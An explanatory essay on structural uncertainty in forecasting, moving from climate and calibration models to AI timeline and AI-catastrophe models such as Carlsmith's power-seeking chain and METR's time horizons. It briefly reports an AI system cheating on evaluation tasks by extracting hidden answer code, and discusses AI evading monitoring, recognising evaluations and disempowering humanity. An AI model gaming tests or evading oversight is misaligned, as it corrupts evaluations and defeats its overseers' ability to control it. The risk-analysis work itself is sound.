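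Double counting is a practical danger. Ord and colleagues note that an argument can allow for errors in its own parts, but never fully for the possibility that the whole is flawed. The chance of a flaw should therefore cover only what the analysis has left out. The earlier average of 6.7% gave 70% of the weight to a model that gives 1% and 30% to a model that gives 20%. If the analyst included the second model because the first might be wrong, the average already allows for that. Applying a further 30% chance of error with a 20% fallback would count the same doubt twice and raise the total to 10.7%. A further correction is justified only for the chance that both models are wrong.

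### Discrepancy terms for continuous quantities

For a quantity such as a temperature, the equivalent of a fallback is a discrepancy term, an explicit error distribution for the gap between reality and the model at its best parameter values. Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* introduced the standard version in 2001. It represents observation i as

z_i = η(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + ε_i,

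where η(x_i, θ) is the model's output for input x_i and parameters θ, δ(x_i) is the discrepancy and ε_i is measurement error. The discrepancy is an unknown curve. Its prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby inputs tend to have similar values.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) tested the method on an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The model assumes that work is βx, where x is effort and β is efficiency. The true efficiency at low effort is 0.65, but friction wastes a larger share as effort increases, so the actual work is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) reports the results of fitting the straight line without a discrepancy term, for efforts between 0.1 and 4. With 11 observations, the estimate of β was 0.562, with a standard error of 0.029. With 91, it was 0.571, with a standard error of 0.012. The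 extra data shrank the standard error but left the estimate too low, so the true value went from three standard errors away to more than six. With unlimited data the estimate settles at 0.565, and a line with that slope overpredicts the work by 30% at an effort of 10, well outside the range of the data.

Adding the discrepancy term made predictions accurate within the range of the data, and they improved as the data increased. The range of plausible values for β became much wider but still did not include 0.65. The data determine only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy. At an effort of 4, the actual work is 2.17, which is consistent with an efficiency of 0.65 and a discrepancy of −0.43, or an efficiency of 0.5 and a discrepancy of +0.17. The same is true at every other level of effort, so even unlimited data could not separate the efficiency from the discrepancy.

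Prior knowledge of how the model fails can separate the efficiency from the discrepancy. Friction can only waste effort, so the discrepancy should be zero when there is no effort and grow more negative as effort rises. An efficiency of 0.5 would need a positive discrepancy at an effort of 4, which friction cannot produce. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only when they built realistic information of this kind into the prior. Predicting beyond the data is harder, because the analyst also needs to know how the discrepancy behaves there. O'Hagan found that, with the standard prior, the intervals for such predictions were wide and might still not be wide enough.

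### How the IPCC allowed for model error in 2013

Climate scientists face this difficulty when they project warming to 2100, and in its 2013 report the IPCC dealt with it by judgement. It took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the CMIP5 models' projections and called it only "likely", which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a probability of at least 66%. The chance of a result outside the range could therefore be as high as 34%, instead of the 10% implied by the models' spread. Under a scenario of moderate emissions, the range for warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100 was 1.1 to 2.6 °C.

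The IPCC gave several reasons for the lower probability. The CMIP5 ensemble was not designed to explore the full uncertainty. The IPCC had also judged from other evidence that the transient climate response was likely to be within about the same range as the models' values. The lower probability also allowed for uncertainty about how strongly greenhouse gases and other influences would alter the Earth's energy balance. The IPCC applied this reading only to global average temperature between about 2050 and 2100.

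If the distribution were normal and the probability exactly 66%, the standard deviation would be about 1.7 times that of the models, and the 90% range would widen from 1.1–2.6 °C to roughly 0.6–3.1 °C. But the IPCC didn't specify a distribution. It described the ranges as an expert assessment and "not probabilistic". Erica Thompson of the London School of Economics illustrates the same range and uses question marks for the probability outside it.

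That omission matters most for extreme warming. Under the three lower-emissions scenarios, no model projected warming of more than 4 °C above 1850–1900 levels by the end of the century. The IPCC still judged such warming "unlikely" rather than impossible. "Unlikely" covers any probability up to 33%, so someone planning sea defences could not tell from it whether the chance was one in five or one in a thousand.

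## Models of AI timelines and AI catastrophe compared

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe usually depend on two kinds of model. A timeline model forecasts when AI systems will reach some level of ability, and a catastrophe model gives the probability that such systems then cause a disaster. Forecasters have tried several structures for each, and the choice of structure can change the resulting estimate by a factor of ten or more.

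### Cotra's anchors for training compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It estimated how much computation would be needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody could afford it. Nobody knew the amount, so Cotra took six estimates from biology and weighted them by judgement:

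| Anchor for the computation needed | Weight |
|---|---|
| What a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized network on tasks with quick feedback | 20% |
| The same, with feedback of medium length | 30% |
| The same, with slow feedback | 15% |
| Training a network about as large as the human genome | 10% |
| What all animal brains performed during evolution | 10% |
| Unassigned | 10% |

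This is a small logic tree with expert weights. The first anchor starts from about 10²⁴ operations and the evolutionary one from about 10⁴¹, so the forecast depends heavily on the weights. The unassigned 10% allows for all six anchors being wrong. No date is attached to that 10%, so the forecast probability can never rise above 90%.

Cotra's median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The report assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. That later looked too cautious, because researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that language models had achieved a halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. Every anchor used the same assumption, so reweighting the anchors could not have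 corrected it.

### Horizons, coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. This is an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model originally estimated the milestone's date using only METR's time horizons.

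*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that Kokotajlo, who had been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

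The assumed shape of the trend can matter more. Figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply that Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 10.7 more doublings, or 43 months at four months each. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, it would take 27 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

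Disagreement about this shape led the group to look for other anchors. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Their August update added two methods, and the one they favour uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest version, the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially, so the time remaining is

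D × log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1)],

where D is the doubling time of the excess, U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift at which the milestone arrives. Kokotajlo's medians are 5 months, 2 and 20, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Changed input | Months remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
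| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| The milestone needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

The evidence on today's uplift covers most of that range. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, and Kokotajlo takes 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. METR (2026) warned that its study was missing the developers and tasks that AI helps most, since 30% to 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. At the high end, an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, though people who build a tool may overrate it.

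The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, this revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The group expects revenue growth to slow from about tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. Another hundredfold increase would take two years at the old rate and almost three at fivefold.

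Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines them as a mixture, with most weight on uplift. The methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo describes the results as independent and takes the agreement as some reason for more confidence. It is a weak reason, because each method sets only the capability level at which the Automated Coder arrives, and the same model of computing and software progress converts that level into a date. An error in projected computing growth would affect all three. The same people also chose the parameters, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

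The forecasters adjust the model's output for errors they have not found. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. The fallback formula would give the same figures with, for example, a 20% chance that the model is wrong and fallback probabilities of 20% and 40%. One such error, corrected recently, was leaving out the time needed to retrain AI systems with improved algorithms. Including it slowed the predicted progress after the milestone.

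### From faster coding to faster research

A forecast of AI improving itself needs a further structural choice, because researchers do more than write code. METR (2026) compared two ways of converting coding uplift into research uplift. The simpler, similar to one the AI Futures Project uses for labour and computing, is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1 − β),

where Y is research output, q_n and q_o are the amounts of coding and other work, and β is the share of time spent on coding. The alternative has an extra parameter for how easily one kind of work can substitute for the other. At its extreme, research needs the two in fixed proportions.

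Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI speeds up only the coding. With a coding uplift of 2, the first formula gives a research uplift of 1.32 and fixed proportions give 1.25. With a coding uplift of 20, they give 3.3 and 1.6. Under fixed proportions, the research uplift could never exceed 1.67, however fast coding became. It would therefore be hard to tell the two models apart by measuring today's modest uplift, even though their predictions for later differ greatly.

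### A panel with a different question

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

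The panel's date can't be compared with one for the Automated Coder, which concerns only software. The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is if anything a higher standard. Yet according to a comment on the update by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median for it in August 2026 was less than two and a half years away. Different definitions therefore can't explain why the panel's date is about two decades later.

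The conditions may explain part of the difference. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if progress were as fast as technically feasible, which excludes government-imposed slowdowns. The panel's dates are conditional only on AGI arriving before 2100. But forecasters can disagree even when the structure and conditions are the same. According to the same comment, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged, which Lifland called somewhat concerning.

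### One AI system, several time horizons

METR's horizons are themselves the output of a model. It gives an AI system the following probability of completing a task that takes people time t:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where h is the 50% time horizon and β here measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Two parameters fix the whole curve, so results on very short tasks affect the estimate for very long ones. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, though the altered results were better than the real ones. Occasional failures on easy tasks had forced the curve to fall too gently, which pushed the point where it crosses 50% further out.

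Other defensible choices also lower the estimate:

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Using only tasks that are not public | 7.2 hours |
| Both changes | 5.3 hours |

The correction for errors in task lengths is very uncertain, because it adds artificial errors to the data and extrapolates back to the case with no errors. The lengths are still a real weakness. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) states that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times and that the rest are estimated.

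METR also tried different curves, which changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. To compare the curves, METR left out each family of related tasks in turn and predicted its results from the others. A curve with one slope for all AI systems did best, but several others did almost as well. Most of the alternative estimates fall within the published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve.

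The intervals do not cover every structural choice. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, for instance, the system extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on how the analyst scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
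|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval around the first estimate contains neither of the others because it was calculated with cheating counted as failure. If horizons double every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 18 months, so the choice of scoring rule can move a system that far along the trend. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the system was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

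### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known quantitative model of AI catastrophe. His 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* considers AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic situation. It multiplies the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
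|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
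| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell which judgement changed. The total also accounts for the chance that the technology never arrives. Conditional on the first step, the original 5.1% becomes 7.9%, so two people could quote different figures from this model without disagreeing.

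Later in 2022, an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, another grant-maker, put a probability distribution on each step but kept the chain almost unchanged. Its author surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. A computer drew one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The essay's headline risk was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from the survey without this treatment of uncertainty. About half of the simulated results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more.

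The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, as in the logarithmic pool. The ordinary average of the same simulations was close to the Future Fund's figure of 15%. If the simulated results represent uncertainty about the true risk, the law of total probability requires the ordinary average, so the essay does not show that the risk is ten times lower than people thought. The simulation also leaves out any correlation between the steps. The essay's more useful result is that the simulated worlds differed most clearly in whether people could contain a misaligned system, so research on that question could do the most to separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones.

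### Adding an outside view

A 2023 version of Carlsmith's chain, built in the modelling software Analytica, reproduced the effect. As the uncertainty about each step widened, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changed. The model's builders called the apparent fall in risk an illusion, because the effect reverses when the question is reversed.

For example, suppose each of six probabilities is independently equally likely to be 30% or 90%. Their product averages 4.7%, but its geometric mean is 2.0%. If these are the probabilities of steps that must all happen for a catastrophe, the geometric mean gives a lower risk than the average does. If they are the probabilities of conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive, using the geometric mean for survival raises the estimated risk from 95% to 98%.

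The Analytica model also includes estimates from reviewers Open Philanthropy commissioned. Their median implied risk was about 9%, but the estimates varied enormously, and some reviewers were reluctant to accept the six-step structure.

To account for doubts about its structure, the model adds an "outside view", a judgement based on broad classes of similar cases. These include past predictions of human extinction, past forecasts of transformative technologies, and cases of one species displacing another. The user decides how much weight to give these comparisons relative to Carlsmith's chain. If the chain gives 5% and the comparisons suggest 1%, the average is 4% with three-quarters of the weight on the chain and 3% with equal weights. The outside view has the same role as a fallback probability and the same difficulty, because people disagree about which class AI belongs to. The estimated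 risk is high if AI is classed with species displacement and low if it is classed with failed predictions of extinction.

### Survival stories and the number of steps

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the ways in which humanity might survive. Their 2025 paper *AI Survival Stories* describes four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
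- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** AI has dangerous goals, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

Each story is a layer of protection, and catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6%, rising to about 66% if each has a 90% chance.

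Although the paper starts from survival, its arithmetic has the same form as Carlsmith's. Both multiply the probabilities of conditions that all have to hold for a catastrophe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues for the opposite structure, in which many things must all go right for humanity to survive. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets very different results:

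| Structure | Risk if every answer is 50% |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs six steps | 2% |
| Catastrophe needs four layers to fail | 6% |
| Survival needs six conditions | 98% |

A coherent forecaster would adjust their answers to each set of questions and reach the same risk every time, but survey respondents may not. A critic of the 2022 essay argued that people drift towards 50% on unfamiliar questions and fail to condition fully on the earlier steps, so a long chain of steps produces a low total. The critic proposed averaging the results from several structures and expected a substantially higher risk. The essay's author agreed that structural uncertainty deserved a separate study, but thought it could also lower the estimated risk of the particular catastrophe in the contest, for example if a different structure gave deliberate misuse a higher probability than loss of control.

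The essay included one small structural test, which merged the six steps into four. Very low results became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed. The test gives little information about Soares's structure, because the shorter chain still requires every step to happen.

More recent quantitative work has often addressed narrower questions. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps and asked experts how an AI system's benchmark scores would affect the number of attacks, their success and the damage they cause. Analysts can compare parts of these models with real attacks, but they can't make such a comparison for models of permanent human disempowerment. However, the cyberattack models do not estimate the total risk of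 catastrophe, and some of their inputs come from experts simulated by language models, whose errors may be correlated.

### What the models share

These models provide fewer independent estimates than their number suggests. Carlsmith's report, the 2022 survey and the Analytica model use the same chain with different numbers, so their agreement is not evidence for the chain. The models also estimate different outcomes, so an analyst would have to convert the estimates to a common definition and date before averaging them.

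| Model | Outcome | Source of the judgements | Shared structure or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's anchors | Transformative AI | Cotra, at Open Philanthropy | One forecast of computing and algorithms for all anchors |
| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder, then AI that matches top experts | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead | METR's horizons and uplift study, Anthropic's staff surveys, Epoch's index |
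| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI, as agreed by most of the panel | Experts, with superforecasters for comparison | No single model, but panellists may read the same evidence |
| Carlsmith's chain | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Carlsmith, at Open Philanthropy | Six steps |
| 2022 survey | Catastrophe from out-of-control AI, with no end date | 42 readers of websites on AI risk | Carlsmith's steps, slightly adapted |
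| Analytica model | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, by 2070 unless the user changes the date | Open Philanthropy's reviewers and the user | Carlsmith's steps, plus an outside view |
| Survival stories | Destruction of humanity by AI | The user | Four layers, multiplied as in Carlsmith's chain |

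## Building a multi-model estimate of AI catastrophe

An analyst can combine several of these structures into one estimate. All the probabilities and weights in the example below are illustrative, so the total shows how the calculation works and is not a forecast.

### One event and three structures

The analyst first has to define the event, because the published models estimate different outcomes. Here the event is that AI systems acting outside human control kill at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2070. This excludes deliberate misuse and any permanent loss of human power without mass deaths. The analyst would have to re-estimate both Carlsmith's chain and the survival stories for this event.

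In the first structure, every step in a chain must happen for catastrophe to occur. In the second, four layers of defence must all fail, each with about a two-thirds chance of failing. The third uses a reference class, such as past warnings of disaster from new technologies. A fallback probability covers the case where none of the three is adequate.

| Structure | Estimate | Weight | Contribution |
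|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of steps | 5% | 0.4 | 2.0% |
| Layers of defence | 20% | 0.3 | 6.0% |
| Reference class | 1% | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Fallback | 10% | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Total | | 1.0 | 9.2% |

The layered model has less than a third of the weight but supplies about two-thirds of the total. To avoid double counting, the fallback's weight should cover only mistakes that would undermine all three structures.

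The weights are hard to interpret as probabilities that each structure is true. A chain and a set of layers can both describe the same process correctly, and a coherent forecaster would then get the same answer from both. The weights measure how much the analyst trusts the answers each set of questions produces, so the law of total probability doesn't strictly require a linear pool. A logarithmic pool of the same four figures gives 6.1%.

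### Changing the inputs

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| Move 0.2 of weight from the chain to the layers | 12.2% |
| Move 0.2 of weight from the layers to the reference class | 5.4% |
| Fallback of 1% | 8.3% |
| Fallback of 50% | 13.2% |
| Each layer has a 1/2 chance of failing | 5.1% |
| Each layer has a 3/4 chance of failing | 12.7% |

The fallback has a limited effect on the total because it has only a tenth of the weight. Few people could say with confidence whether each layer's chance of failure is two-thirds or three-quarters, but moving from the first to the second raises the total as much as raising the fallback from 10% to about 45%.

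The 20% also depends on the assumption that the layers fail independently. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival stories, Grossi (2025) argues that the relationships between the layers make disaster more likely than it first appears. Suppose society is equally likely to manage AI badly, so that each layer has a 90% chance of failing, or to manage it better, so that each has a 43% chance. Each layer's average chance of failing is still about two-thirds, but the chance that all four fail rises from 20% to 35%, and the total becomes 13.6%.

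*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most models assume independent parameters, even though AI capabilities tend to improve together. Modelling the connections between parameters takes a lot of work, since ten parameters have 45 pairs, and the extra assumptions may add more uncertainty than they remove.

### What the structures share

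The chain and the layers both depend on when sufficiently capable AI arrives, how hard it is to align, and whether people can contain it if alignment fails. Suppose both use the same forecast, which gives a 65% chance of arrival by 2070. The total should be 12.3% if the right figure is 90%, and 4.9% if it is 30%. Changing the models' weights could not correct this error.

The reference-class model doesn't use the arrival forecast, but the person who chooses the class has probably read the same arguments as everyone else. If all three models had given about 9%, their agreement would therefore have been weak evidence. With a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, three models provide only as much information as 1.25 independent ones.

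Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less than researchers' estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave an average answer of 10.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question had a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 23 points. Treating the models as independent would give a standard error of only 0.3 points for their average. But the models learned from overlapping text, so their answers may largely repeat published figures.

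Jackson and colleagues write that confidence in a risk estimate increases when models built on different assumptions converge on it. That holds only if the models would probably have disagreed had the estimate been wrong. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that agreement about which precaution works best may matter more than agreement about the size of the risk. But shared assumptions can produce agreement about precautions too. For example, the chain and the layers both multiply their factors, so halving any one factor halves the result in either model.

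### Which methods carry over

Jackson and colleagues recommend maintaining several models and cite Bayesian model averaging in weather forecasting as a precedent, but there is almost no data on AI catastrophe for updating the weights. If each of the four estimates spreads its risk evenly from 2027 to 2070, ten years without a catastrophe would lower the layered model's weight from 30% to 29.2%. The change would be even smaller if the models put most of the risk in later decades.

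Stacking would do worse, putting all the weight on the reference class after those ten years because it has the lowest estimate.

A structured expert procedure is feasible but takes a lot of expert time. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, to cover just one of the nine cyberattack models described earlier. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates diverged more as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

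Language models are a much cheaper substitute for people, but they produced a lower estimate of total risk and less uncertainty, especially for more capable AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that using them may be circular, because they have the same kind of design as the systems being assessed.

Logic trees carry over best to AI catastrophe, because analysts can use them to trace a disagreement without any record of catastrophes. If one analyst gets 9.2% and another gets 12.2% by moving 0.2 of the weight from the chain model to the layered model, that choice explains the whole gap, because 0.2 × (20% − 5%) is 3 percentage points. They can't use the tree to determine who is right, but they can focus on why they trust the layered model differently instead of arguing about parts of the calculation on which they agree.

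### Scoring the models on intermediate outcomes

Catastrophe models may also predict things that people can observe sooner, such as the date of a new capability, the number of serious incidents, or how often safeguards fail. Analysts could use those outcomes to adjust the weights.

A 2022 forecasting tournament gives some idea of how well this might work. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

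Multiplying the probabilities that each group gave to the results on four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, gives a ratio of about 65 to one in the experts' favour. That would raise the experts' weight from 50% to 98%. But all four results reflect the same period of rapid progress. If together they provide only as much evidence as one typical result, the ratio is about 2.8 to one and the experts' weight is 74%.

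Analysts may learn little about catastrophe even from a correct score for AI progress. Among the tournament's participants, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. This is a crude test, since the accuracy scores also covered subjects such as the price of hydrogen, and the next large group of questions won't have answers until 2030. But so far it gives analysts no good reason to prefer the risk estimates of the more accurate forecasters.

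Safeguard tests could distinguish between models much faster. Suppose one version of the layered model implies that monitoring misses 5% of an AI system's attempts to evade it, and another implies 20%. Five misses in 100 independent tests would favour the first version by about 12,000 to one. It is hard to know whether the result applies outside the test. Participants in the workshop worried that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them, and later systems may be better at evasion.

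Incident records have different problems. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI contributed to an attack. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will also be harder to find attacks made without AI, which are needed as a baseline.

Even perfect records of everything short of a catastrophe would leave some steps untested. The probabilities of the first four steps in Carlsmith's chain multiply to about 14%. If observations confirmed that figure, the total would still depend on his fifth step, in which the damage grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power. With his last step kept at 95%, a probability of 5% for the fifth step gives a total of 0.6%, and a probability of 80% gives 10%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good proxies for such long-run outcomes as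 elusive.

### Whether such a figure should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases or a reliable theory. Scientists have both for asteroid impacts, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI catastrophe has neither, so forecasters have only their own judgement. They add that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk of catastrophe if it is. In the worked example, the fallback's 10% estimate and its weight of 0.1 are both guesses.

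Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting records can't expose people who exaggerate rare risks, so a good record might not justify trusting someone's judgement about those risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event and report it, except that one never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show, using the logarithmic score, that the other is better.

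That figure is for two forecasters who answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, about 110,000 would be enough, or about 1,100 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Among those 1,100 events, the forecaster who always said 1% would expect 11 to happen, but only five or six would. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their broader objection still stands, because accuracy on other rare events may not carry over to AI.

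The strongest reply is that governments have to choose anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that doing nothing is also a choice, and that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to rely on either. Without numbers, officials would still act on some view of the risk, but others would find that view harder to check.

An example in Hickman (2024), *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, shows how useful such checks can be. Someone puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a hugely disruptive AI-assisted cyberattack, which they consider 1% likely. The essay doesn't mention that these figures are inconsistent. The attack scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

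This reply supports using numbers to reason about AI risk, but it doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor. They mainly worry that governments will restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, based on figures that reasonable people can reject. The worked example would be weak support for such a restriction, since modest changes to its inputs move its estimate between about 5% and 14%.

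Narayanan and Kapoor instead favour policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. In a comment published with the essay, a reader replies that the risk could also be high, so the policies should work well in that case too. The same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

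### Belief and plausibility

Lohn instead objects that a single probability hides how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. He imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief in an outcome is the strength of the evidence for it, so belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are known to be blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Estimating a single probability from those three sides alone would give 1/3.

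For AI, Lohn proposes asking experts for three numbers that sum to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N). An expert who answers [0.25, 0.75, 0] and one who answers [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 25%. Plausibility is 0.25 for the first expert, who claims to know everything relevant, and 0.997 for the second, who claims to know almost nothing. A policymaker might reasonably pay for more research after hearing the second answer but not the first.

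The analyst can use belief and plausibility to avoid one of the guesses in the worked example, the fallback probability, by treating the fallback's weight of 0.1 as ignorance. Belief in a catastrophe is then 8.2%, all of it from the three structures, and plausibility is 8.2% + 10%, or 18.2%. The total would cover the same range if the fallback probability varied from 0% to 100%.

The other weights still affect the result. Moving 0.2 of the weight from the chain to the layers raises belief to 11.2% and plausibility to 21.2%. Lohn's method for combining experts also requires judging how reliable each one is. He shows that an analyst who considers an expert only 30% reliable would change [0.2, 0.8, 0] to [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The 30% works much like a model weight, and there is no record of catastrophes from which to calculate it.

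The analyst must also choose a rule for combining the answers. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and assigns the rest of each expert's certainty to no catastrophe. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility both become 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. If the experts' remaining 85% and 80% were assigned to ignorance instead, both rules would give a belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1.

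Belief measures therefore shift most of the weighting problem elsewhere. They also don't settle a decision when the threshold falls between belief and plausibility. If a precaution is justified only when the risk is above 12%, a belief of 8.2% and a plausibility of 18.2% don't determine whether to take it. Lohn acknowledges that different combination rules can give strange and varied results, and recommends asking about the evidence for and against a catastrophe as well as its probability. These questions take little effort to ask, and the answers could show whether two experts disagree about the evidence or about how much they don't know.

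### What to ask of a published figure

Readers should first check which event an estimate covers, by what date, and what it assumes about precautions. Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why the assumption about precautions matters. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop preparing to deflect one. Likewise, a low estimate for AI could depend on safety work, and readers might take the estimate as a reason to cut that work.

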